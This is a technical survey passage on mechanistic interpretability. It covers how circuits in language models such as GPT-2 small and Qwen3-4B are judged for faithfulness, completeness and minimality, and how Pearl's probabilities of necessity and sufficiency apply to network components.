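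"Completeness" has other uses. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes 189 heads that Qwen3-4B uses to label a sentence after seeing a few labelled examples. It calls the circuit complete within the relevant layers because knocking out the remaining heads there does not hurt performance. The knockout actually improves it. On one set of prompts, the circuit alone favoured the right label by 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the intact model, because the omitted heads in the late layers on balance reduce this preference. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, that difference would count against the circuit.

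### Should a circuit include its backups?

In the two-chain example, C1 and C2 both run on every prompt, so an account of what the model does should mention both. Backup heads are a harder case. Niels and Iván describe a task that requires node A and either B1 or B2, where B1 normally suppresses B2. In the intact model, A and B1 perform the task. But if K is B1, the circuit of A and B1 fails, while the model still performs the task using B2. A complete circuit must therefore include B2, even though B2 contributes nothing until the researcher intervenes. Niels and Iván call this a design decision that one could argue either way.

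The case against including B2 is that an explanation should cover only the components that produce the behaviour, and an inactive backup does not. When mains power is lighting a lamp, a standby generator is not part of the reason the lamp is on. Wang and colleagues informally define a complete circuit as one that contains all the nodes "used to perform the task", which seems to exclude a backup like B2, but their formula requires it. The damage that activates a backup may also never occur in normal use.

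Gong and colleagues instead argue that an explanation is inadequate if it fails under knockout, because knockouts are how researchers test causal claims. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on any measure that examines components one at a time in the intact model. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns more generally that researchers who change one component at a time will systematically miss causes when several are each enough to produce the effect. Omitting backups also matters in practice, because a developer who disabled the three Name Movers to stop GPT-2 small from naming the indirect object would find its behavior almost unchanged.

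Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. If the backups were idle on an ordinary prompt, they don't belong in an account of what produced "Mary" there, but they are needed to predict what the model will do after an intervention. A researcher can serve both purposes by listing the backups separately, along with the damage that activates them.

For the indirect-object circuit, though, the distinction between active and idle heads is unclear. When Gong and colleagues knocked out only the eight documented backups, the logit difference fell by 0.30, slightly more than the 0.28 it fell when they knocked out only the Name Movers. The number of backups also depends partly on a cut-off that Wang and colleagues describe as arbitrary. They kept the eight heads whose effect exceeded 2% after the Name Movers were knocked out. And once a circuit includes its backups, K can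 include them too, so a strict completeness test may reveal further heads that compensate when the backups are removed.

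## Minimality: is every part of the circuit needed?

The whole model is a faithful and complete circuit of itself, so neither criterion stops a researcher from padding a circuit with parts that do nothing. Minimality is meant to keep such parts out. Wang and colleagues require every node v of a circuit C to make a difference after the researcher has knocked out some set K of other circuit nodes. The minimality score is

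|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|,

and the circuit is minimal if, for every v, at least one K makes this score large. (Wang and colleagues misprint the formula in their main text; this is the version they give with their results.)

The definition of minimality includes the set K to account for redundancy. In the model with two parallel chains, a1–b1 and a2–b2, removing a1 from the four-node circuit changes nothing, because the other chain still works. But if K is {a2, b2}, the circuit without K scores 1, and removing a1 as well lowers the score to 0, so a1 has a minimality score of 1. The same argument works for the other three nodes. A researcher can prove that a node passes by finding a single K with a large score, whereas completeness requires a small gap for every K.

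Wang and colleagues found such a set for all 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit. For many heads, K is simply the rest of the head's own class. Four of their results show the range:

| Head | K | Logit difference without K | Without K and the head | Score as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Duplicate Token) | The other two Duplicate Token Heads | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 9.6 (Name Mover) | The other two Name Movers | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
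| 7.3 (S-Inhibition) | The other three S-Inhibition Heads | 0.43 | 0.24 | 5% |
| 9.0 (Backup Name Mover) | The name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Head 9.6 is supposed to promote the right name, but the logit difference went up when Wang and colleagues removed it. The head still passes the minimality test because the score ignores the sign of the change. Passing therefore shows that a head affects the logit difference, but doesn't confirm the role that the researchers gave it.

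Head 9.0 passes the minimality test with a score change of 0.04. Wang and colleagues call effects of this size non-trivial, though they concede that some heads contribute little, and their definition sets no threshold. In the same set of results, the intact circuit scores 2.62, but their faithfulness result implies 3.10, a discrepancy twelve times as large as head 9.0's effect. The before-and-after figures presumably come from the same prompts, which would remove much of the noise, but 0.04 is still hard to interpret without knowing how much removing an irrelevant head would change the score.

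### Comparing a part with irrelevant parts

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, supplied a comparison of this kind for edges. They removed an edge e* from the circuit C* and averaged the absolute change in score over the prompts. Call this average δ(e*, C*). They then "inflated" the circuit by adding a random path with at least one new edge, removed one of the new edges, and measured the same quantity, δ(eᴵ, Cᴵ). Repeating this with many random paths shows how much difference a supposedly useless edge makes. Their null hypothesis is

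P(δ(e*, C*) > δ(eᴵ, Cᴵ)) > q*,

where q* is a proportion chosen in advance. In words, the circuit's edge matters more than a randomly added one at least that often. If the data reject this for any edge, after a correction for the number of edges tested, the circuit contains an unnecessary edge. A circuit gets the benefit of the doubt, so a test with few random paths would pass almost anything.

Shi and colleagues ran this test alongside two other strict ones. In the equivalence test, they check whether the circuit and the model outscore each other about equally often. In the independence test, they knock out the circuit and check whether the scores of the rest of the model are statistically unrelated to those of the intact model.

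| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits hard-coded into models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (repeating an earlier sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completing "from the year 1973 to the year 19") | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence failures are weak evidence against the circuits, because a circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail. Circuit A in the earlier faithfulness example would pass, because it scores above the model on one prompt and below it on the other.

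The minimality result is more informative. The indirect-object circuit has unnecessary edges by this test, although all its heads passed Wang and colleagues' test. Both findings can be true because a necessary head can have unnecessary edges, and because Shi and colleagues remove one edge from an otherwise intact circuit, where a backup head may contribute little. They also report that two of the circuits discovered in trained models approximated those models almost as accurately after 20% of the edges were removed. The test's weak point is its assumption that random paths are useless. If some of them matter, the comparison is too demanding and useful edges can look unnecessary.

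### Useless parts that protect each other

Both tests ask about one part at a time, so two useless parts can each make the other look necessary. This happens in Niels and Iván's example of constants that cancel, where the output is the sum of a useful node A and two nodes that always output −1 and +1. A knockout sets a node to zero. The answer is right only if the two constants cancel or are both absent:

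| Circuit | F |
|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 | 1 |
| A, −1 | 0 |
| A, +1 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | 0 |
| A | 1 |

Removing any one node from the full circuit ruins the output, so every node passes the minimality test with K empty. The full circuit is also faithful and complete, but so is A on its own, which has a third of the nodes. The circuit of A and −1 also counts as minimal, although it can't do the task.

Whether a circuit is minimal also depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. If the two constants are merged into one node, O, that node always outputs 0. Knocking out O then never changes the score, whatever K is, so the circuit of A and O is not minimal. Splitting O back into the two constants makes the circuit minimal again without changing the computation. Niels and Iván find this perverse because a finer division ought to reveal more things to remove, and it often does. For example,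 an MLP layer with one useful neuron and 99 idle ones would pass the minimality test as a single node, but the idle neurons would fail if each neuron were a node. Researchers who claim minimality therefore need to specify the nodes, and circuit sizes are not comparable between a paper that counts heads and one that counts edges.

The example works only if a knockout sets a node's output to zero. A node that always outputs −1 also has an average of −1, so replacing its output with the average changes nothing and correctly shows that the node is not needed. Wang and colleagues used averages, so their circuit avoids this particular failure. Two nodes that output a varying number and its negative could still make each other look necessary, at least under a score such as accuracy, which drops if removing only one of them causes errors.

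### Stricter kinds of minimality

An obvious repair is to test the removal of groups as well as single nodes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define several versions of minimality and separate them with a small network. It takes two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and has six nodes:

- v1 outputs x2;
- v2 and v3 both output x1;
- v4 and v5 both output x1 XOR x2, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match;
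- v6 always outputs 0.

The network combines all six with XOR. Anything XORed with itself gives 0, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the output is x2. A circuit counts as faithful if it outputs x2 for every input. The two-chain circuit completes the comparison:

| Circuit | Each node matters after some knockout | Each node matters in the undamaged circuit | No proper subset is faithful | No smaller circuit is faithful |
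|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, b1, a2, b2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| v1, v2, v3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| v2, v4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| v1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the circuit of v1, v2 and v3, removing any single node gives the wrong output, but removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which gives the right output alone. The pair v2 and v4 computes x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2), which is x2. Neither node in the pair can compute x2 alone, but v1 can. Hadad and colleagues call the last three properties local, subset and cardinal minimality. Wang and colleagues' criterion, in the first column, is the weakest of the four.

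Subset minimality conflicts with completeness, although it seems a natural choice and formal definitions of actual causation contain a similar clause. A complete account of the two-chain model has to include both chains, but either chain alone is faithful, so the complete account is not subset-minimal. The indirect-object circuit also fails this standard, because it contains the 13-head naive circuit, which is more faithful. Half of its heads would therefore count as surplus.

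The conflict disappears if a subset counts as a replacement only when it is both faithful and complete. The two-chain circuit then passes, because dropping any node makes it incomplete. The circuit of A, −1 and +1 fails, as it should, because A alone is faithful and complete. Checking this takes no measurements beyond those of the full completeness test, which is already very slow.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

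Many automatic methods use some version of greedy search. They start with the whole network, try removing each component in turn, and keep every removal that leaves the circuit faithful. On the XOR network, this search removes v6 and then can't remove anything else, because removing any one of the other five nodes gives the wrong output. It ends with five nodes, although one would be enough.

Hadad and colleagues prove that the greedy search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Under this condition, if removing a node makes the circuit unfaithful, every smaller subset without that node is also unfaithful, so the search never has to test the node again. Circuits in language models can violate the condition. With a tolerance of 0.2, the naive indirect-object circuit is faithful, but the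 larger circuit that contains it is not.

A stricter definition of faithfulness can guarantee monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit to match the network over a continuous range of inputs. It must also match for every set of activations outside the circuit that inputs from a range at least as wide can produce, subject to a technical condition on how those activations combine. They certify such properties with software that proves bounds on a network's output.

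Circuit size depends partly on the range of inputs over which the circuit must match the network, so a circuit can be small because its test was weak. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, circuits that matched the network at sampled inputs had 12.6 neurons on average, but only 19% of them matched it throughout the surrounding range. Circuits certified for the whole range averaged 15.8 neurons and took about ten minutes each to find, compared with a third of a second for the smaller circuits.

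Even with monotonicity, the smallest faithful circuit can be hard to find. Call a set of components a blocking set if knocking it out leaves no faithful circuit. In the two-chain model, the smallest blocking sets are {a1, a2}, {a1, b2}, {b1, a2} and {b1, b2}, since each breaks both chains. A faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest set with this property is the smallest faithful circuit. In this model, it could be {a1, b1} or {a2, b2}. Finding the smallest such set is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Listing the blocking sets can also take exponential time.

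Approximation does not solve this problem in general. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, reported proofs that understanding circuits remains intrinsically hard even without the usual practical obstacles, and that it is inapproximable, so researchers can't count on an efficient method that gets close. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, introduced a much weaker goal called quasi-minimality. It requires only that at least one component be indispensable, so a circuit with one indispensable component and a thousand unnecessary ones would qualify. Binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of tests that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, about 20 for a million components.

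These hardness results concern the worst case, and particular networks may be easier. Hadad and colleagues searched small image classifiers for blocking sets of up to three components and used these to calculate a lower bound on circuit size. Some of their greedy circuits were as small as the bound allows, which proves that no smaller circuit would have worked. Current verification software can't handle the largest models.

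### Several minimal circuits in one network

Even with unlimited computing power, faithfulness, completeness and subset minimality can leave more than one candidate circuit. The XOR network has 16 faithful circuits, and five of them are subset-minimal, meaning that they have no faithful proper subset: {v1}, {v2, v4}, {v2, v5}, {v3, v4} and {v3, v5}. All five are also complete, because the nodes outside any faithful circuit XOR to 0 and so add nothing to the model's output, whatever a researcher knocks out inside the circuit.

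The circuit of v1 suggests that the network copies x2, whereas the pairs suggest that it combines x2 with x1 and then cancels x1 out. Researchers usually find a circuit before interpreting it, so their explanation may depend on which circuit their search finds. Choosing the smallest circuit would select v1, but its smaller size is not evidence that the network relies on v1 more than on v2, since knocking out either one gives the wrong output.

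GPT-2 small shows a milder form of this. Wang and colleagues report that the exact choice of Backup Name Mover Heads makes little difference to how their circuit behaves, so a somewhat different set of backups would have done about as well.

### Behaviours that many heads share

Minimality is easiest to apply when a few components do most of the work. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes a case where they don't. Its circuit for labelling sentences includes about ninety "readers", which look back at examples of the right class and copy their labels, and about two dozen "brakes", which push against the most recent label. The researchers measured each group's effect on Qwen3-4B's preference for the right label in nats, the units of the natural logarithm:

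| Heads knocked out | Change in preference | Same number of random heads | Largest effect of one head in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 | −0.09 |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 | +0.13 |

A loss of 0.74 nats roughly halves the odds in favour of the right label, but each reader accounts for only a small part of that loss. In Llama-3.2-3B, knocking out 24 heads that suppress the preference raised it by 1.90 nats, although none of the 288 heads tested individually changed it by more than 0.12 nats.

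This pattern arises mainly because small contributions from many heads add up, although backup heads would produce a similar one. No head in Qwen3-4B writes more than 0.2 nats directly to the output, so if heads supply a preference of 1.3 nats directly, at least seven must contribute. When the researchers replaced the sentence to be labelled with one of the other class, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct change in the output and 46 for 80%. These direct effects don't rule out a single earlier head that controls many later ones, but knocking out any one head caused a loss of at most 0.14 nats, which is evidence against such a head.

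The readers are not interchangeable either. Knocking out 17 of the 20 reduced performance by 0.89 nats on one set of prompts, and quadrupling the output of the remaining three still left it 0.46 nats lower. The effects of single heads also don't reliably add up to the effect of the group. In layers 22 and 23, removing all the heads that the researchers had not yet assigned a role reduced performance by 0.36 nats, while their individual effects summed to almost zero. Removing some of these heads improved performance when done alone, but not once the others were gone.

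The researchers conclude that their account departs from a sparse circuit, and they did not run Wang and colleagues' test with other heads knocked out. Many of the heads might well pass it, since each term in a sum changes the total a little, but the result would depend heavily on the threshold. Instead, they treat the readers and the brakes as populations and check that the direction a population reads or writes in activation space matters more than random directions do. In effect, each population becomes a single, coarser node. Merging the constants −1 and +1 showed that neither was needed. Merging twenty readers, however, combines individual effects below 0.1 nats into a single effect of 0.74 nats.

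## Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality compare average scores over many prompts. An average can't distinguish a component that helps a little on every prompt from one that decides the answer on some prompts and has no effect or does harm on the rest. Pearl's probabilities of causation instead measure how often a cause has its effect in individual cases. He devised them for questions about people, such as whether a drug caused a particular patient's recovery. They apply to networks if we treat the prompt as the patient and the component as the drug.

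### Three probabilities and their conditions

Let X be the state of the component, on or off, and let Y be 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Y_on is the value Y would take on a given prompt if a researcher set the component to "on", and Y_off is the value it would take with the component off. In this notation, the definitions that Tian and Pearl (2000) give in *Probabilities of Causation* are:

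- probability of necessity: PN = P(Y_off = 0 | X = on, Y = 1)
- probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y_on = 1 | X = off, Y = 0)
- probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(Y_on = 1 and Y_off = 0)

The vertical bar means "given that". Of the cases where the component was on and the behaviour occurred, PN is the share that would have failed with the component off. A court faces the same question when it decides whether a sick person who worked with a toxic chemical would have fallen ill without it. Of the cases where the component was off and the behaviour failed, PS is the share that would have succeeded with the component on. The 2% in the earlier drug example is a PS, because it concerns patients who went without the drug and died. PNS has no condition, so it is the share of all cases in which the behaviour would occur with the component on and fail with it off.

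None of the three determines the others, but one equation links them:

PNS = P(X = on, Y = 1) × PN + P(X = off, Y = 0) × PS.

Each case where success depends on the component is either a success with the component on or a failure with it off, so the two terms together count every such case once.

### A hundred prompts

Suppose a researcher runs 100 prompts twice each, once with a component on and once with it off:

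| With the component on | With the component off | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | 40 |
| Success | Success | 30 |
| Failure | Failure | 25 |
| Failure | Success | 5 |

The component raises the success rate from 35% to 70%, an average effect of 0.35. PNS is 0.40, from the first row.

PN and PS need a further assumption about when the component is on. PS applies only to runs with the component off, and in normal use it is always on. Suppose a coin toss decides the component's state on each run, so that the runs in each state are a fair sample of all 100 prompts. Of the 70 prompts that succeed with the component on, 40 fail with it off, so PN is 40/70, or 0.57. Of the 65 that fail with it off, 40 succeed with it on, so PS is 40/65, or 0.62.

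PNS is larger than the average effect because of the five prompts in the last row, which the component harms. PNS is the share of prompts the component helps, 0.40, and the average effect is that share minus the share it harms, 0.05.

### Why data on people usually give only bounds

Nobody can fill in such a table for patients. A patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and the other outcome never happens. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes causal inference as filling in the missing entries of a table in which every row lacks one of its two outcomes. A randomised trial estimates the two success rates, here 0.70 and 0.35, but many different populations have those same rates:

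| | Success only with it on | Success either way | Failure either way | Success only with it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest helped | 35 | 35 | 30 | 0 |
| The example | 40 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Most helped | 65 | 5 | 0 | 30 |

A trial can't tell these populations apart, although the treatment harms nobody in the first and 30% of people in the last. Tian and Pearl express the limits as

max(0, P(Y_on = 1) − P(Y_off = 1)) ≤ PNS ≤ min(P(Y_on = 1), P(Y_off = 0)),

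which gives 0.35 to 0.65 here. These bounds are sharp, meaning that no analysis of the same data can narrow them without a further assumption.

Bounds on PN and PS also depend on who received the treatment. Tian and Pearl call X exogenous if P(Y_on = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X = on), and likewise for "off". This means that the people who took the drug do as well on it as the whole population would. Assigning the drug by coin toss ensures this. In the drug example the condition fails badly, because doctors choose patients who would survive anyway. Under exogeneity, dividing the PNS bounds by 0.70 gives a PN between 0.50 and 0.93, and dividing them by 0.65 gives a PS between 0.54 and 1. Without exogeneity, neither a trial nor ordinary observation alone can bound PN, but the two combined can.

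The lower bound on PN has a legal use. Under exogeneity, PN is at least 1 − 1/RR, where the relative risk RR is the rate of the outcome with the cause divided by the rate without it. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding a defendant responsible. Tian and Pearl show that this is a cautious version of the "more probable than not" standard, since an RR above 2 guarantees that PN exceeds one half. In the 100-prompt example, RR is exactly 2, so the lower bound is 0.50, although the true PN is 0.57.

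To get a single number instead of a range, researchers often assume monotonicity, meaning that switching the cause on never turns a success into a failure. Epidemiologists call this "no prevention" when the cause is a risk factor and the outcome a disease. If X is also exogenous, all three probabilities equal their lower bounds, so the example would give a PNS of 0.35, a PN of 0.50 and a PS of 0.54. All three are too low, because monotonicity rules out the five harmed prompts and the formulas then equate PNS with the average effect. The assumption is doubtful for attention heads, because a head that lowers the score of whatever name it attends to will help when that name is wrong and hurt when it is right.

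Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, get a single number by assuming instead that the outcome under one setting of the causes is statistically independent of the outcome under another. They warn that this assumption is inappropriate if a hidden factor affects both outcomes. In the example, the prompt is such a factor, because some prompts are easy and others hard whatever the component does. A researcher who ignored this and multiplied the two rates would get a PNS of 0.70 × 0.65, or 0.455.

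| Method | PNS | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes known for each prompt | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Two success rates, exogeneity only | 0.35–0.65 | 0.50–0.93 | 0.54–1 |
| Exogeneity and monotonicity | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Exogeneity and independent outcomes | 0.455 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Better information about each case can narrow the range without either assumption. *Causality in the Can* (2024), a study of Diet Coke and body fat, gives bounds for a population divided into groups, computed within each group and then averaged by group size. Suppose 60 of the 100 prompts use one template, on which the component raises successes from 15 to 55, and the other 40 use a second template, on which it lowers them from 20 to 15. The lower bound is then 0.40 + 0 and the upper bound is 0.45 + 0.15, so PNS lies between 0.40 and 0.60. The drop on the second template also means that the component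 causes failures on some prompts.

If each prompt forms its own group and the network is deterministic, every success rate within a group is 0 or 1. Both bounds are then 1 for a prompt that needs the component and 0 for any other, so the overall bounds both equal 0.40.

### Running the same prompt twice

The main advantage of networks over patients is that we can observe both outcomes for the same prompt. As Asiaee notes, the prompt and the intervention together determine the logits. So if success means that "Mary" has a higher logit than "John", two runs per prompt give both Y_on and Y_off. We can then calculate PNS for those 100 prompts by counting, and have to estimate it only for other prompts.

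If success means that the program prints "Mary", the random choice of token matters too, and the two runs must use the same noise. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) does this by storing the state of the random number generator at each token and reusing it. Restarting from the same seed can fail if the second run begins from a text of a different length, because the random numbers then line up with different tokens. A knockout avoids that problem because it leaves the prompt's length unchanged. If a researcher has kept only the printed text, the noise is unknown. In that case, Ravfogel and colleagues draw noise values consistent with the text, which gives a range of possible counterfactual texts.

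Even with recorded noise, the answer depends on how the program turns random numbers into tokens. Take a single prompt on which the probability of "Mary" is 0.70 with the component on and 0.35 with it off, and suppose the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1. Here are two possible rules:

1. Print "Mary" if u is below her probability. "Mary" then appears only with the component on when u is between 0.35 and 0.70, so PNS is 0.35.
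2. Use the same rule if her probability is at least one half, but otherwise print "Mary" if u is above 1 minus her probability. "Mary" then appears only with the component on when u is below 0.65, so PNS is 0.65.

Both rules print "Mary" with the right probabilities, so no experiment with fresh noise could distinguish them. Yet they give the lowest and highest values of PNS that the bounds allow. Chatzi and colleagues choose the Gumbel method partly because it excludes rules like the second. Under this method, a printed token changes only if its probability falls relative to some other token's. With two tokens, this amounts to monotonicity, and PNS is 0.35.

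A researcher can read the rule from the program's code, so the counterfactual question has a definite answer for that program. But two programs could run the same network with different rules, and few people would want an attention head's necessity to depend on which program runs the network. Defining success by the logits avoids this problem.

### Can anyone check a counterfactual about a network?

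Joshi and colleagues count necessity among the counterfactual claims they consider largely unverifiable, because calling a component necessary means that removing it would have changed the output on a specific prompt. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the counterfactual question is what it would have written if its layer-5 activation had been the one it produces for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's procedure for answering such questions is to infer the background conditions of the original run, make the change, and recompute the output under the same conditions. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the second step, because it lacks the structural model that the other two need.

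For a claim about activations, this is too strict. The only background conditions are the prompt and any sampling noise. A researcher who has recorded both doesn't need to infer them and can compute the new output by running the network, which is itself the structural model. If the patched run prints "Rome", the model would have printed "Rome" with that patch. The researcher still has to specify what else stays fixed, such as whether later heads may react to the change, but each choice defines a different question that the researcher can answer with one more run.

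The objection is much stronger for concepts such as refusal, because a researcher must first find the change in activations that corresponds to the concept alone. Joshi and colleagues point out that several ways of translating activations into concepts may fit the same evidence. If every positive text in a dataset is about holidays and every negative one is about illness, a researcher can't tell from the data whether a direction represents sentiment or topic.

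Ravfogel and colleagues found a related problem when they compared original texts with counterfactual ones from GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B. Interventions meant to change a narrow property, such as gender, also altered unrelated parts of the continuation. So although each counterfactual text was exactly what the model would have written after the edit, it didn't show what the model would have written if only that property had been different.

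McGrath and colleagues are confident in treating the network as a causal model of its own computation, but they do not claim that it has learned a causal model of its training data. We therefore can't infer anything about how the network represents people or gifts from knowing that head 9.9 is necessary for "Mary" on some prompt.

### What a researcher must choose first

PN, PS and PNS are undefined until the researcher chooses a binary event, an "on" and an "off" value, and a population of prompts. Each choice can change the result.

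The choice of event matters because network outputs are usually continuous. Suppose a knockout lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.5. The component was necessary on that prompt if success means a difference above 1, but not if it means a difference above 0. The average effect doesn't depend on such a threshold, which is one reason to report it as well.

The component's activation is also continuous, so treating it as having two values is a simplification. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect*, extend the theory to causes and effects with several values. In their example, a cancer patient wants to know the probability that surgery would kill him, chemotherapy would change nothing and radiation would cure him. In a trial, these outcomes followed the three treatments in 71%, 61% and 63% of cases. From the trial alone, the joint probability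 could be anywhere from 0 to 0.61. For a network, a researcher can try each value on the same prompt and count how often the specified combination of outcomes occurs across prompts.

The choice of runs to compare also matters. A knockout on a clean prompt compares the intact run with a run in which one component is off, and PN, PS and PNS can all use that pair. Denoising compares corrupted runs with and without one clean activation restored. Both tests address sufficiency in some sense, but in denoising the rest of the network also carries corrupted information. A researcher therefore can't use a necessity rate from noising and a sufficiency rate from denoising as Pearl's PN and PS in the equation for PNS, because the two rates describe different pairs of runs.

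Finally, the choice of prompts can determine the result in advance. Suppose a researcher keeps only the 70 prompts that the intact model gets right. PN is still 0.57, but PNS rises from 0.40 to 0.57. PS rises from 0.62 to 1 whatever the component does, because every remaining prompt succeeds with it on. Filtering also removes the five harmed prompts, so monotonicity appears to hold. It doesn't affect PN, which is defined only over successes, but it makes PS meaningless.

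### Different quantities under the same names

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) uses the names PN and PS for quantities other than Pearl's. Its PS is the probability of the outcome given that a factor is present, and its PN is the probability that the factor is present given the outcome. The paper compares PS and PN to the precision and recall, respectively, of a classifier that predicts the outcome from the factor.

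If the 100 prompts run equally often with the component on and off, Watson and colleagues' PS is 70/100, or 0.70. Their PN is 70/105, or 0.67, because 70 of the 105 successful runs have the component on. If 90% of runs have it on, their PN rises to 0.95, although the component's effect on each prompt is the same. Now suppose the component never changes any output, so 70 prompts succeed either way and 30 fail either way. Pearl's PN and PS are then both 0, while Watson and colleagues' are 0.50 and 0.70 if the component is on in half the runs.

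They chose these definitions so that their framework would cover logical and statistical uses of "necessary" as well as causal ones. They prove that it can reproduce Pearl's quantities if the researcher builds the set of cases in a particular way. In that construction, Pearl's necessity becomes the sufficiency of the factor's absence for the opposite outcome. Precision and recall help describe when a behaviour occurs, but a high value of either isn't evidence that the component makes a difference.

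Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, stay closer to Pearl's definitions but condition on different events. They explain the predictions of classifiers for time series, such as heart recordings, by selecting parts of the input. One run keeps the selected parts and replaces everything else with baseline values, and a second replaces only the selected parts. Their PN is the probability that the second run changes the original prediction, given that the first preserves it. Their PS is the probability that the first run preserves the prediction, given that the second changes it, and their PNS is the probability that both happen. Pearl's PN instead conditions on the original run, in which the rest of the input is intact.

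The two-chain model shows that Ma and colleagues' definitions can differ greatly from Pearl's. Suppose the selected components are a1 and a2, one from each chain. The intact model performs the task but fails without them, so Pearl's PN for the pair is 1. Ma and colleagues' PN applies only when the selected components can perform the task with everything else disabled. The pair can't do this, so their PN is undefined and their PNS is 0. Because their PNS requires the selected components to work alone, it is closer to a combination of faithfulness and the removal test. Their method also computes a "soft" necessity score, which is an effect size rather than a probability, because it measures how much the classifier's confidence drops after a change to one hidden factor.

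*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different version of PNS. Its method looks for a region of possible inputs such that inputs inside it give a certain kind of output and inputs outside it don't. It samples the inside and outside inputs separately and multiplies the two success rates. This is reasonable for regions, since an input inside has no natural counterpart outside. For a component, the two runs on each prompt are naturally paired, and multiplying the rates would discard the pairing and give 0.455 instead of 0.40.

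### From input features to network internals

Most work applying these probabilities to neural networks concerns inputs. The earlier methods that Chen and colleagues review apply them to features, words, attributes and parts of graphs. In one of Watson and colleagues' experiments, a sentiment classifier wrongly classified the text "read book forget movie" as positive. Keeping "read", "forget" and "movie" was sufficient for that classification, and replacing any one of those words with "plate" reversed it. This identifies the words the classifier responded to, but not the parts of the network that processed them.

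A second group of papers also applies PNS to internal features, but as a training goal. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) scores the features in a classifier's last layer by a lower bound on PNS and encourages the classifier to give high-scoring features more weight. *Seeking the Sufficiency and Necessity Causal Features in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2024) does something similar for features that combine several kinds of data, assuming exogeneity and monotonicity to make PNS computable. *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) uses PNS for networks that learn new categories over time and writes it as the weighted sum of sufficiency and necessity terms given above.

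The first two of these papers need assumptions or bounds because their outcome is the correct label, which depends on the world as well as the network. Rerunning a network can't show how a film review's true sentiment would have differed if the review had lacked some feature. Circuit researchers instead study how the network's own answer would have differed, which they can find by rerunning the network.

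Direct measurements of this kind on internal parts are still rare, though *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports per-example rates of necessity, sufficiency and both for concept-related components of vision-language models. Circuit researchers mostly report average effects. But an ordinary knockout experiment already runs every prompt through both the intact and the damaged model, so once researchers have defined success, they can calculate PN, PS, PNS and the number of harmed prompts without further runs.

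## Alternative routes, joint requirements and backup components

Whether a component is necessary or sufficient depends on how the network combines its output with those of other components. Removing a head changes nothing if another head supplies the same signal. Restoring a signal also has no effect if a later head needs a second, different signal that is still missing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen et al.) describes such combinations as logic gates and uses a toy model to show how they affect the circuit criteria.

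### AND, OR and additive gates

The toy model has four inputs, each of which is 1 when on and 0 when off:

- B1 = A1 AND A2, so B1 is 1 only if both inputs are on;
- B2 = A3 OR A4, so B2 is 1 if at least one input is on;
- C = B1 + B2, which is the output.

Suppose a clean prompt turns all four inputs on, so C is 2, and a corrupted prompt turns them all off, so C is 0. Patching one component at a time gives:

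| Component | Noising it in the clean run | Denoising it in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| A1 or A2 (AND) | C falls from 2 to 1 | C stays at 0 |
| A3 or A4 (OR) | C stays at 2 | C rises from 0 to 1 |
| B1 or B2 (additive) | C falls from 2 to 1 | C rises from 0 to 1 |

Noising detects both inputs to the AND gate and neither input to the OR gate, while denoising does the opposite. A greedy search based on noising will keep whichever OR input it tests last. If it tests A3 first, noising A3 changes nothing, so the search discards it, and A4 then looks essential.

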